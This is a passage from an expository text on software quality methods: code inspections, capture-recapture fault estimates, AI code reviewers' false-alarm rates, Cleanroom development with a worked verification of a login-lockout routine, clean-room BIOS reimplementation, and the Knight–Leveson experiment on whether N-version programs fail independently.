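NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where the study took place, then made reading part of its normal process and was surprised that this had very little effect on defects. Basili and his colleagues suspected that developers were reading carelessly because they expected testing to catch what they missed. In a further experiment, developers who knew they could not test afterwards read more effectively. The laboratory also suspected that projects were holding inspections without teaching anyone a reading technique.

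### Do meetings and bigger teams help?

Fagan's procedure takes a lot of staff time on a large project. At Lucent Technologies, a release of the software for one telephone switch could need about 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more people. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), including Lawrence Votta of Bell Laboratories, tested which parts of the procedure were worth the effort. Over 18 months they followed 88 inspections of a compiler that Lucent was building, with more than 55,000 new lines of C++. For each piece of code, they randomly chose the reviewers, the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of separate teams (one or two), and whether the author had to fix the first team's findings before the second team began.

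Teams of two found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four, and both found more than a single reviewer. Two small teams found no more than one team with the same total number of people. Requiring the defects found by one two-person team to be repaired before a second team's review raised the median wait for the meeting from about 10 working days to 20 and did not reliably increase the number of defects found.

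The researchers dropped the arrangements that seemed too slow or ineffective, so they ended up with 26 inspections by a single team of two, 13 by a single team of four, and only 7 by one person. The results come from one group of developers and count the defects found rather than the share of defects found, because nobody knew how many the code contained. The researchers found no difference between two reviewers and four, which is fair evidence against a large difference, but they could have missed a small one.

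The value of meetings is less settled. In this experiment, reviewers first noticed 30% of the defects at the meeting, whereas the figure was only about 5% in Votta's earlier study of 50 design inspections. Porter and colleagues suggest that design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly, or that their larger teams leave fewer defects to find at the meeting. In an earlier experiment with students, groups also failed to record some defects that members had found while preparing, and these losses offset the gains from defects first noticed at meetings. Even the 30% doesn't prove that meetings were necessary, since the reviewers might have found as many defects by spending those hours reading alone.

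Only 13% of the issues the reviewers raised during preparation were true defects, meaning faults that required a change to how the program ran. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. Automated tools could handle many of the style issues.

The same data may explain why adding people or meetings had so little effect. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues found that differences among reviewers, authors and code explained far more of the variation in defects found than how teams and sessions were arranged. They concluded that better techniques for finding defects would help more than better procedures. The experiment did not test such techniques, because its reviewers had no checklists or assigned roles. Its results are therefore not evidence against active reviews or perspective-based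 reading, but they do suggest that any benefit from those methods would not come from splitting reviewers into small groups.

### Estimating what readers missed

Two reviewers who work separately can use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults they both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

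Suppose reader A finds 20 faults in a design, reader B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20, or half. If B finds half of all faults, then B's 15 must be half the total:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about 5 of the estimated 30 remain unseen. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If they had shared 8 faults instead of 10, the estimated total would have been 37 or 38, with about 10 unseen.

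The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find the faults A found than the faults A missed. This is often false when the readers have the same training. Suppose the design contains 60 faults, of which 30 are omissions that neither reader would notice. The two lists could be the same as before, so the estimate would still be 30, but 35 faults would remain unseen instead of 5.

The estimate can be far too low even when each reader has some chance of finding every fault. Suppose 20 of the 60 faults are easy, and each reader independently has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 40 are hard, and the chance is 10%. On average, each reader will find 18 easy faults and 4 hard ones, or 22 in all. They will share 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2 easy faults and 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4 hard ones, or 16.6 in all. The estimate is then 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29, less than half the true number.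 Both readers find most of the easy faults, so the overlap is large, which makes it look as though few faults are left.

Readers who look for different things cause the opposite error. If one checks only timing and the other only interfaces, they may find almost none of the same defects, and the estimate becomes far too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues gave up the method because their inspectors often found completely different defects. In a NASA project, only 26% of the faults were found by both readers of the same code. Giving reviewers different roles may improve a review, but it makes this estimate harder to use unless at least two people take each role.

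Fagan estimated the remaining errors more simply, from the share that inspections usually find. If that share is half and an inspection finds ten errors, about ten remain. This avoids comparing readers, but it assumes the team did as well as usual, and the usual rate depends on errors that somebody found later.

### Lightweight review and AI reviewers

Most companies now review code more simply than Fagan's inspections did. A programmer submits a small change through an online tool, a colleague comments on it, and the programmer revises it until the colleague approves. In *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change at Google was 24 lines, that most changes had one reviewer, and that the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. This process keeps the second reader and the follow-up from Fagan's inspections,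 and the tool now records the follow-up. Google's reviewers don't hold a meeting, paraphrase the code aloud or keep to a fixed reading rate.

The Lucent results support dropping the large team, but they give less support for relying on one reviewer. But Lucent's inspections typically covered about 300 lines, so one person may well be enough for 24 lines. A reviewer who sees only small changes can still miss a flaw in the overall design, and the code is already written by the time of the review.

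Lightweight review also does more than find defects. Bacchelli and Bird interviewed and surveyed Microsoft developers and classified hundreds of their review comments for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. More of the comments suggested improvements to working code, and reviews also helped colleagues learn about one another's code.

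AI systems can now do some of this reading. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code, and reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that it caught more bugs than people paid to review the same kind of code. The model also flagged bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and flagged fewer nonexistent ones.

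False alarms were a larger problem in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, a 2025 test by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep had the two coding agents search 11 open-source web applications for security flaws, and its staff checked the reports. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, but 86% of its reports were false alarms. Codex found 21, with 82% false alarms. At Lucent, about half of the issues human reviewers raised were false alarms, though they were looking for any kind of problem, not only security flaws. Semgrep sells a competing kind of tool, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The test also couldn't measure what share of the vulnerabilities the agents found, because nobody knew how many the applications contained.

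Frequent false alarms take up the time of the people who check the reports, which is already scarce where AI tools have increased the amount of code awaiting review. Running an AI reviewer again takes little effort and may well find errors the first run missed, since Semgrep's repeated runs often produced different findings. A second run is much weaker evidence that few errors remain, because two runs of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of errors would then be too low.

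## What is Cleanroom development, and did it work?

Cleanroom development does not allow developers to test their code. NASA's developers read code more effectively when they knew they could not test it afterwards. Harlan Mills developed the method at IBM in the early 1980s. He named it after the dust-free rooms where manufacturers make integrated circuits, because it aims to keep faults out rather than remove them later. Apart from the name, it has little in common with clean-room reimplementation.

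Programmers usually write some code, run it, fix what goes wrong and repeat until it seems to work. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) wanted to end this private debugging. Cleanroom developers work from a precise specification and check their code by reasoning about it and reading one another's work. The test team is the first to run it. Mills and colleagues accepted that people make mistakes in reasoning too, but claimed that testers find these much more easily than the mistakes debugging leaves behind.

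### Black, state and clear boxes

Cleanroom developers describe each part of a system three times, adding internal detail each time. Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, a 1993 paper from IBM, defines the three descriptions as functions:

- A black box gives the response to each stimulus from the history of earlier stimuli: (stimulus, history) → response.
- A state box replaces the history with stored data: (stimulus, old state) → (response, new state).
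- A clear box does what the state box does, but gives the procedure that does it.

In the login rule, a wrong password at 9:10 is a stimulus. If the earlier failures came at 9:01, 9:02, 9:04 and 9:06, the response is to lock the account. If the first of these came at 9:00 instead, the account stays open because that failure no longer counts. A black box must specify the response for every such history, but it doesn't mention lists, counters or databases, so the designer can choose how to implement the rule.

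To write the state box, the designer decides what the software must remember. The earlier table of states and transitions for the login rule is close to a state box, since it records the times of recent failures and the time when a lock ends. Developers then check the state box against the black box. If the designer had stored only the number of failures, both histories above would leave the same number, four. They require different responses, so the check would fail before anyone had written code.

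The clear box is an ordinary program. It may use further black boxes, such as one that checks a password against the stored password, and developers refine each in the same way.

### Verifying part of the login rule

Mills's way of checking a clear box is called functional or function-theoretic verification. It treats each piece of a program as a mathematical function that turns the data before it runs into the data afterwards. The developer writes down what each piece is supposed to do, which is its intended function, and the team asks whether the code does it. Linger gives the questions for the three basic structures, where f is the intended function, p is a condition, and g and h are smaller pieces of program:

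| Structure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Sequence: g, then h | Does g followed by h do f? |
| Branch: if p, then g, else h | When p is true, does g do f? When p is false, does h do f? |
| Loop: while p, do g | Does the loop always end? When p is true, does g followed by f do f? When p is false, does doing nothing do f? |

The following routine handles a wrong password that arrives at time *t* on an open account. F is the list of earlier failures on record, oldest first. The intended functions are in square brackets.

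```
[apply the login rule to a wrong password at time t]

  [delete every failure that no longer counts]
  while F is not empty and its first time is 10 minutes or more before t
      delete the first time from F

  [lock the account if F has four or more times; otherwise add t]
  if F has four or more times
      then empty F, lock until t + 30 minutes, refuse and report the lock
      else add t to the end of F and refuse
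```

The routine is a sequence made of a loop and a branch, so there are 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 questions.

Verifying the sequence means checking that deleting old failures, and then locking or adding, applies the rule. It does, because after the first step F contains exactly the failures that still count, so four times in F means four failures that count. The deletion wasn't in the table, but it changes no response, because a failure that is too old now will be too old at every later attempt.

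**The loop.** Each pass deletes one time from a finite list, so the loop must end. When the condition is true, the first time in F is too old. Deleting it and then every other old failure is the same as deleting every old failure, so the second answer is yes. When the condition is false, either F is empty or its first time is recent. The list is in order, so the later times are recent too, and doing nothing is correct.

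The branch locks the account for thirty minutes when F contains four or more failure times, and otherwise adds the new failure. The answer to both correctness questions is yes. If the programmer had written "more than four", the second answer would have been no, because with exactly four earlier failures the routine would have recorded a fifth and left the account open.

All six answers are yes, but the last answer for the loop assumed that the times in F are in order, which is true only if the clock never goes backwards. Suppose the server uses local time, and someone enters a wrong password at 1:59 on the night the clocks go back. A minute later the clock reads 1:00, and a second wrong password arrives. F now contains 1:59 followed by 1:00. The loop stops at the first entry, so both failures stay on record until the clock reaches 2:09, seventy minutes after the first one. In Jackson's terms,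 the verification has revealed an unstated fact about the environment. A team that asked the question carelessly would have missed it, and few testers would think to run the program when the clocks go back.

The method is appealing because it requires a finite number of questions. A loop can run any number of times, so a program can have an unlimited number of paths, and each test covers only one. Linger's paper includes a procedure with several loops that takes exactly 15 questions to check. The same questions apply to a large program because its top level is also made of sequences, branches and loops, though these may contain whole subsystems.

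Most of this happens aloud at a review, where the team goes through the questions and every member has to agree with each answer. Teams may also write out proofs where lives depend on the software. Linger argues that an error can survive only if every member gets the same question wrong, which is true of errors in applying the questions. But people who work together can easily share a misreading of the specification, and they may all accept an argument that none of them has followed. The six answers also can't show that the login rule is a good one.

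### Increments and the test team

A Cleanroom project delivers software in increments, each adding functions to a system that already runs. At IBM a typical increment had 5,000 to 15,000 lines. The developers pass each increment to the test team, which Linger calls the certification team, and start on the next. The basic structure comes first, so it gets the most testing. If an increment does badly in testing, managers can change how the developers work before they write the rest.

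The test team's main job is to measure reliability. Its members estimate how often users will perform each operation, draw test cases at random in those proportions, and use the times between failures to calculate how reliable the software will be in use. They also test some rare situations in which a failure would be catastrophic. The developers fix any faults found and verify the code again.

### IBM's own results

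The people who invented and promoted Cleanroom also published most of the early results. Mills and colleagues reported on three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines each. Developers found more than 90% of the defects before anyone ran the code, compared with the usual 60%, and productivity was at least as good as expected from ordinary development.

By 1993 Linger could list Cleanroom projects totaling more than half a million lines of code. Testers had found between 0 and 5.1 errors per thousand lines, with an average of 3.3. He put the usual figure for software entering unit testing at 30 to 50 per thousand lines. He counted Cleanroom errors from the first time anyone ran the code, whereas many ordinary projects get lower counts by leaving out the errors that programmers find in their own unit tests.

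The best-known of these projects was the COBOL Structuring Facility, a product that rewrote tangled COBOL programs in a more orderly form. It required 52,000 lines of new code, and testing led to 179 corrections, or 3.4 per thousand lines. According to a later account quoted in Prechelt's *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, a set of lecture slides from the Free University of Berlin, the product restructured half a million lines of customers' code in a field trial that revealed ten errors, only one in the most serious class. The same account gives productivity as 740 lines per person-month, when the industry average was about 150.

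These figures are impressive for a complicated product, but the comparisons behind them are loose. An industry average covers software and programmers of every kind. Linger's list also mixes projects that used all of Cleanroom with projects that used only part of it, and several entries cover only a first increment, one of them 600 lines long. IBM ran a centre that taught the method and advised teams on it, so its staff had little reason to look for disappointing projects.

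In one early project, developers verified some parts of the software and debugged others, which allowed a closer comparison. According to Mills and colleagues, the verified parts provided about half the product's functions but had a quarter of its errors and under a tenth of its severe failures. Errors in the verified parts also took about a fifth as long to fix. This is better evidence than a comparison with an industry average, but Mills and colleagues don't explain how the project decided which parts to verify. If the debugged parts were harder to write, that could explain the difference.

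### The Maryland experiment

*Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) compared 15 teams of students at the University of Maryland. Each team had six weeks to build the same electronic message system, with functions such as sending mail, reading it and managing mailing lists. The students averaged 1.6 years of professional experience. They used a language called Simpl-T, partly because few of them would already know it and partly because the researchers could keep the Cleanroom teams away from a working compiler. The finished programs ran from about 800 to 2,300 lines.

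The ten Cleanroom teams could check their programs' syntax but could not run them, and relied on code reading, walkthroughs and inspections. The other five teams could run and debug their programs, and also used modular design and design reviews. Every team sent its program to an independent tester at milestones it chose and got back a list of the tests that had passed and failed. Both groups therefore worked in a fairly disciplined way, and differed mainly in whether developers could run their own code.

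For the final test, the researchers asked eleven experienced users of a university mail system how often they used each function. They used the answers to generate fifty random user sessions and ran them on each product.

| Measure | Cleanroom average | Other teams' average | Chance of so large a difference if the methods were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% | 8.8% |
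| Sessions passed, leaving out repeats of the same failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 5.5% |
| Sessions passed, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% | 13.4% |

Six of the ten Cleanroom teams delivered at least 91% of the required functions. All ten made every delivery they had scheduled, but only two of the five teams not using Cleanroom did. This difference in deliveries is the clearest result of the experiment, and there would be only a 0.6% chance of seeing it if the methods were equal.

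The evidence on quality is less secure. The percentages in the last column come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference in Cleanroom's favour. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. When the researchers counted repeated failures, the gap between the averages grew, but the rankings of the two groups overlapped more, so the evidence for a real advantage was weaker. This full count is arguably the better guide to what users would experience, because they encounter every repeat. Selby and colleagues concluded that the Cleanroom developers paid less attention than the others to certain parts of the system.

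One of the five comparison teams was a single, highly experienced person who did poorly. Without that team, the chance figures rise to 19.7% for functions delivered and 12.8% for sessions passed without repeats. Cleanroom was also taught in 1982 and the other method in 1983. The researchers thought any resulting bias would favour the 1983 class, which learned about modular design earlier in the course. Selby ran the tests himself and must have known which method each class had used, and scoring the functions was partly a matter of judgement.

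Mills and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that Cleanroom improves productivity as well as quality. But Selby and colleagues did not record how much effort the teams spent, so their results can't support the claim about productivity. The results do support the more modest claim that, on a small program, developers who never ran their code did at least as well as developers who could.

Some of the Cleanroom students also found it hard to picture the user interface, and they felt their systems were less friendly as a result. Verification against a requirements document could not have helped with this. The researchers suggested building a prototype of the interface first and adding what people learned from it to the requirements.

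### NASA's first Cleanroom project

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory then tried the method on production software. *The Cleanroom Case Study in the Software Engineering Laboratory* (Green, Kouchakdjian and colleagues, 1990) describes the project, which built a ground system to determine a research satellite's attitude. The system had about 34,000 lines of code, mostly in FORTRAN, and the team developed 31,000 of them with Cleanroom. Three or four developers and two or three testers worked on it from January 1988 to January 1990, alongside other projects that used the laboratory's normal method.

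The developers wrote their code on personal computers and had no access to the mainframe where it would run. They gave it to the testers on floppy disks. Of the 101 subroutines, which averaged 258 lines each, 62% compiled at the first attempt, and nearly all the mistakes in the rest were typing errors such as missing commas.

The team adapted the method considerably. The developers thought in terms of state boxes but never managed to build real ones into the design. Because they had too little time for training, they read code line by line from top to bottom instead of working out what each group of statements computed. The project is therefore better evidence about careful reading and separate testing than about function-theoretic verification.

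Faults came to light mostly before anyone ran the code:

| Activity | Faults found | Share of the total | Commonest kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design reviews | 542 (projected from a sample) | 32% | Data declarations, interfaces |
| Code reading | 883 | 53% | Data use, data declarations |
| Compilation | 74 | 4.5% | Syntax |
| Testing | 175 | 10.5% | Interfaces, data use |

Two developers read each piece of code, and only 28.5% of the faults they found in executable code were found by both. The 26% quoted earlier is Basili's later figure for the same project. Green and colleagues reasonably took the low overlap as a sign that the second reader was worth having. It is also a reason to be cautious about relying on unanimous agreement, since each reader missed many faults that the other found. Basili had expected more consistent results and suspected that the readers were not applying their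 technique well.

The Cleanroom developers split their coding time almost equally between writing and reading code, whereas the laboratory's programmers normally spent about six hours writing for every hour of reading. *Software Process Improvement in the NASA Software Engineering Laboratory* (McGarry, Pajerski and colleagues, 1994) reports that design took about a third of the total effort with Cleanroom, compared with 23% on the laboratory's other projects.

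Three accounts of Cleanroom's benefits give different figures. Green and colleagues, who wrote before acceptance testing had finished, reported 3.3 errors per thousand lines in testing, against a usual 6, and 4.9 lines per staff hour, against a usual 2.9. This amounts to 45% fewer errors and nearly 70% more output. Linger later reported 4.5 errors per thousand lines and an 80% gain in productivity. Basili reported 25% fewer failures in testing and about 30% more output. Errors found in acceptance testing may explain why the later error rates are higher, but not why the productivity figures differ.

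According to all three accounts, the project did better than usual. The comparison of errors was in one way unfair to Cleanroom, because the Cleanroom total included mistakes that other teams would have found in unit tests, where the laboratory did not formally count errors. But the project also had unusual help from a University of Maryland observer who knew the method and spent 10 to 15 hours a week with the team, answering questions and adjusting the procedure.

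### A changing specification

Mills and colleagues wrote that Cleanroom "requires stable specifications as its basis." They meant stable within each increment, and they expected the method to expose gaps in a specification early enough for managers to address them. The NASA project tested this well because the laboratory's specifications changed constantly. A typical system of its kind went through 150 to 200 formal updates.

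People on the project worried about this beforehand, but Green and colleagues found that the changes caused no more trouble than on other projects. The team had spent 30% of its design effort studying and correcting the requirements before designing anything. The developers also kept a detailed written design, which they thought made changes easier. This fits the earlier distinction between a specification that never changes and one that changes under control. However, the evidence is partly the developers' impressions of a single project.

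The testers had a harder time. Each change could alter which functions a test case covered, and some of the data they needed came late from other groups. The system also gave its operators few choices, so tests drawn at random from expected use were nearly all alike. The testers abandoned many of these cases and left much of the checking until the last increment. A stable specification may therefore have mattered more for Cleanroom's testing than for its development, a difference the overall finding does not show.

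### Larger projects

The laboratory then ran two more Cleanroom projects. Its own staff built a system of about 20,000 lines, and again had a lower error rate than usual, though they were less productive than the first team. A contractor built the other system, which Basili puts at 160,000 lines. This project did not match the smaller projects' gains in error rate or productivity. McGarry and colleagues could not tell whether the method had failed to scale up or the contractor's team had lacked training and motivation. Basili adds that the team worked off site, with less access to support.

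The laboratory therefore waited for a fourth project before adopting the method as standard. That project was also large and used the same type of contractor team, but Basili calls its results "very positive". By then the laboratory had improved its training and relaxed the rules, for instance by letting developers compile their code before anyone read it. The fourth project makes size alone a less likely explanation for the third project's disappointing results.

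Cleanroom also appears to have worked at Ericsson. Prechelt reports that 73 people there used it for 33 months to write a 350,000-line operating system for telephone switches. Testing found about one defect per thousand lines, and development productivity rose by 70%. The figures come from a paper at a 1993 Cleanroom symposium, where speakers were more likely to present a success than a failure.

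### Why did so few teams adopt it?

By the mid-1990s Cleanroom had good published results and detailed instructions. *Cleanroom Software Engineering Reference Model* (Linger and Trammell, 1996) defined the whole process for the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Defense Department. But Cleanroom had not spread, and its supporters were already having to explain why. The *Cleanroom Pamphlet*, a collection of articles from about the same time, includes Johnnie Henderson's "Why Isn't Cleanroom the Universal Software Development Methodology?"

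Part of the answer is that Cleanroom takes a long time to learn. The week-long course and other preparation took only 4% of the hours on NASA's first project, but McGarry and colleagues estimate that the laboratory needed about 26 months, from the first training to the start of the second project, to understand the method. It also had the help of a university research group, which few companies have. Prechelt thinks that only highly trained engineers can produce reliable verification arguments, and that an organisation needs disciplined habits before it starts.

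Programmers find the ban on running code the strangest feature of Cleanroom, but most who tried the method were willing to use it again. At Maryland, 24 of the 28 Cleanroom students who finished missed running their programs at least somewhat, though this had no relation to the quality of their work. Asked whether they would use the method again as programmers, 4 said they would for all projects, 18 for some, and 5 only if they had to. Some may have wanted to please their teachers. Everyone on NASA's first Cleanroom project was also willing to use the method again, including people who had been sceptical at the start.

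These answers come from people who had already been through the training, so we can learn little from them about programmers who refused to try. Green and colleagues noticed that the ban could also slow developers down, because without access to the computer they might spend longer searching the documentation for an answer than it would take to test it. The problem is probably worse now, because programmers depend on far more software written by other people, and a trial run takes seconds. IBM ran into it early, on a graphics editor that relied on hundreds of functions from outside the project. Testers found 5.1 errors per thousand lines, the highest rate on Linger's list, and the team traced most of them to misunderstandings of the outside software and the language.

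The need for a precise specification is probably the most important obstacle, because it rules the method out for much ordinary software. Prechelt notes that formal specification is often difficult for interactive systems, and the Maryland students' trouble with their user interface is a small example. NASA's specifications changed often, but they contained many exact algorithms and followed a format that everyone knew. A team that is still finding out what its users want has no comparable specification to verify its software against.

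Random testing according to expected use was difficult too. According to Prechelt, Michael Deck and James Whittaker reviewed fifteen years of Cleanroom testing in 1997 and found that models of use became very complicated for programs with many possible inputs, and that keeping developers and testers apart did more harm than good. They recommended closer cooperation between the two, with ordinary tests for coverage and for faults that reappear after a change. NASA's testers had similarly realised that talking to the developers earlier would have got them more useful diagnostic output.

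Managers also had reason to hesitate before adopting Cleanroom. Until NASA's fourth project, the independent evidence consisted of a student experiment, two successes on modest-sized systems and a disappointing result on a large one. Ordinary reviews offered some of the same benefit while still letting developers run their code.

Several parts of Cleanroom are now common on their own. Teams deliver software in small increments, and a colleague usually reads each change before it is merged, although the author has normally run it first. Prechelt teaches the method mainly for the attitude that developers should prevent defects instead of relying on tests to find them. He suggests using its verification in agile projects, for components with complex logic where reliability is critical. He also suggests keeping the correctness argument in the source code, beside the lines it explains. For the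 login routine, that would mean leaving the bracketed intended functions in the program and adding a note that the clock must never go backwards.

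## Do separate implementations of one specification fail independently?

Clean-room reimplementation keeps programmers from seeing the code of the program they are replacing. The best-known cases date from the early 1980s, when other manufacturers wanted to sell computers that could run software written for the IBM PC. They could buy most of the same parts as IBM, but IBM owned the copyright on the BIOS, a small program on a chip that starts the machine and gives other software access to the keyboard, screen and disks.

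IBM had printed the BIOS code in a manual, and companies that copied it were sued. Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had glanced at the code could taint the project. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion says the company therefore used two programmers. One read IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did. The other, who had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from that specification. Compaq launched its computer in November 1982. Phoenix Software later sold other manufacturers a BIOS developed similarly. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, Tom Jennings wrote Phoenix's specification and Ira Perlow helped turn it into software.

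The purpose was to avoid infringing copyright. Russ (2026) explains in *Can AI Legally Clone Open Source?* that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so new code that does the same job need not infringe. Some people now apply this argument to AI systems that rewrite existing programs.

The arrangement also tests whether the specification is complete. A programmer who can read the old code may fill a gap in the document without noticing it. Compaq's second programmer had to ask or guess, and a wrong guess could stop an existing program from running. Jennings's specification covered features that IBM had documented without promising to keep, presumably because programs relied on them. But the test can't show whether IBM's code was right. Any mistake in that code could become part of the specification, and a compatible machine had to repeat the mistake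 if other programs depended on it.

A dispute between the chip makers Intel and NEC over microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, showed that programs written separately can still be alike. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel cited similar errors in the two companies' microcode as evidence of copying, while NEC blamed the similarities on hardware constraints. NEC also hired a contractor to write microcode from a specification alone, and some of the contractor's routines resembled both companies' code. The judge concluded that compatibility had left programmers little choice in those routines.

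### N-version programming

N-version programming depends on separately written programs failing at different times. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s. N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs and uses the majority's answer.

When two versions disagree, neither has a majority, but the disagreement can trigger a safe response. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two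 programs disagreed.

Suppose each version fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

or one input in a million. Three versions contain three pairs, so at least two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a million. Voting would make the system over 300 times as reliable as a single version. Supporters of the method argued that teams could then spend less on testing each version, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

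The benefit shrinks quickly if failures coincide. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and do so independently, both fail on one input in a million. If the second version fails on a tenth of the inputs where the first fails, both fail on one input in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program in Pascal. The program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The finished versions ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines.

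The researchers took care to keep the specification from causing shared errors. An earlier project had run into ambiguities in it, so they rewrote it first. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email, sending the answer to everyone if a question exposed a general flaw. Each student received 15 sets of test data with the correct results. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

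The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in the earlier project. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about 20 years of use.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and even the worst was right on 99%. But they failed together far too often:

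| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own measured rate, the expected number would have been about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson calculated that the actual count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

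Two versions written by students at universities on opposite sides of the country show how strong the connection could be. In a million tests, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together, but version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near zero degrees, so a computer working to limited precision can treat two different small angles as equal. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one of the points could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231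 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The specification was clear in both cases, so the researchers blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry.

### Why separate teams fail together

Programmers can work independently and still find the same inputs difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled this by considering all the programs that a population of programmers might write from one specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. With the login rule, five wrong passwords in one minute would probably have a low θ, while a wrong password just after the clocks go back would have a high one.

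A program chosen at random fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*). Two programs chosen independently both fail on it with probability θ(*x*)². To get the failure rate in use, average over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the average pair fails together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never met and made no identical mistakes.

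Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in a thousand, as before. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, instead of the one in a million expected if failures were independent. Three versions with a majority vote fail on about 280 inputs in a million, which is better than the 1,000 for a single version but much worse than the 3 expected under independence.

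Extra versions help less than expected for the same reason. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs, each failing on two inputs in ten thousand, a system would need to bring its failure probability below one in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. Under a distribution of difficulty that they considered reasonable, in which no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, the system would need 17. If most programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

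They invented these distributions because nobody had measured one. Their results are also averages over many possible choices of programmers, so a particular pair of versions may by chance have no failures in common. Both facts limit the model's use for predicting a particular system's reliability, but its explanation of why independence fails doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### The dispute with Avizienis

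Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected strongly to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The main objection was that the students had not done N-version programming properly. Avizienis described N-version programming as a rigorous process with rules for isolation and communication, and called the students' work a "casual programming process" with "classroom programmers". He believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software.

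Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis published it. Each programmer had already tested their own program, and the 200 tests only decided whether it could enter the experiment. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

The critics also pointed to their own later UCLA project, in which teams of two wrote six versions of flight-control software, each in a different programming language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can still make versions fail on the same input, which matters because a voter compares outputs. The UCLA project had reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared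 with about six for Knight and Leveson's, and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to write different programs.

Joseph also disagreed with Knight and Leveson about what counts as a failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make the same mistake, because otherwise the voter can detect that their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson considered it a failure to give no answer when one is required. The right definition depends on the system. A railway can stop its trains when its programs' outputs differ, but an aircraft may have no safe alternative to a working flight computer.

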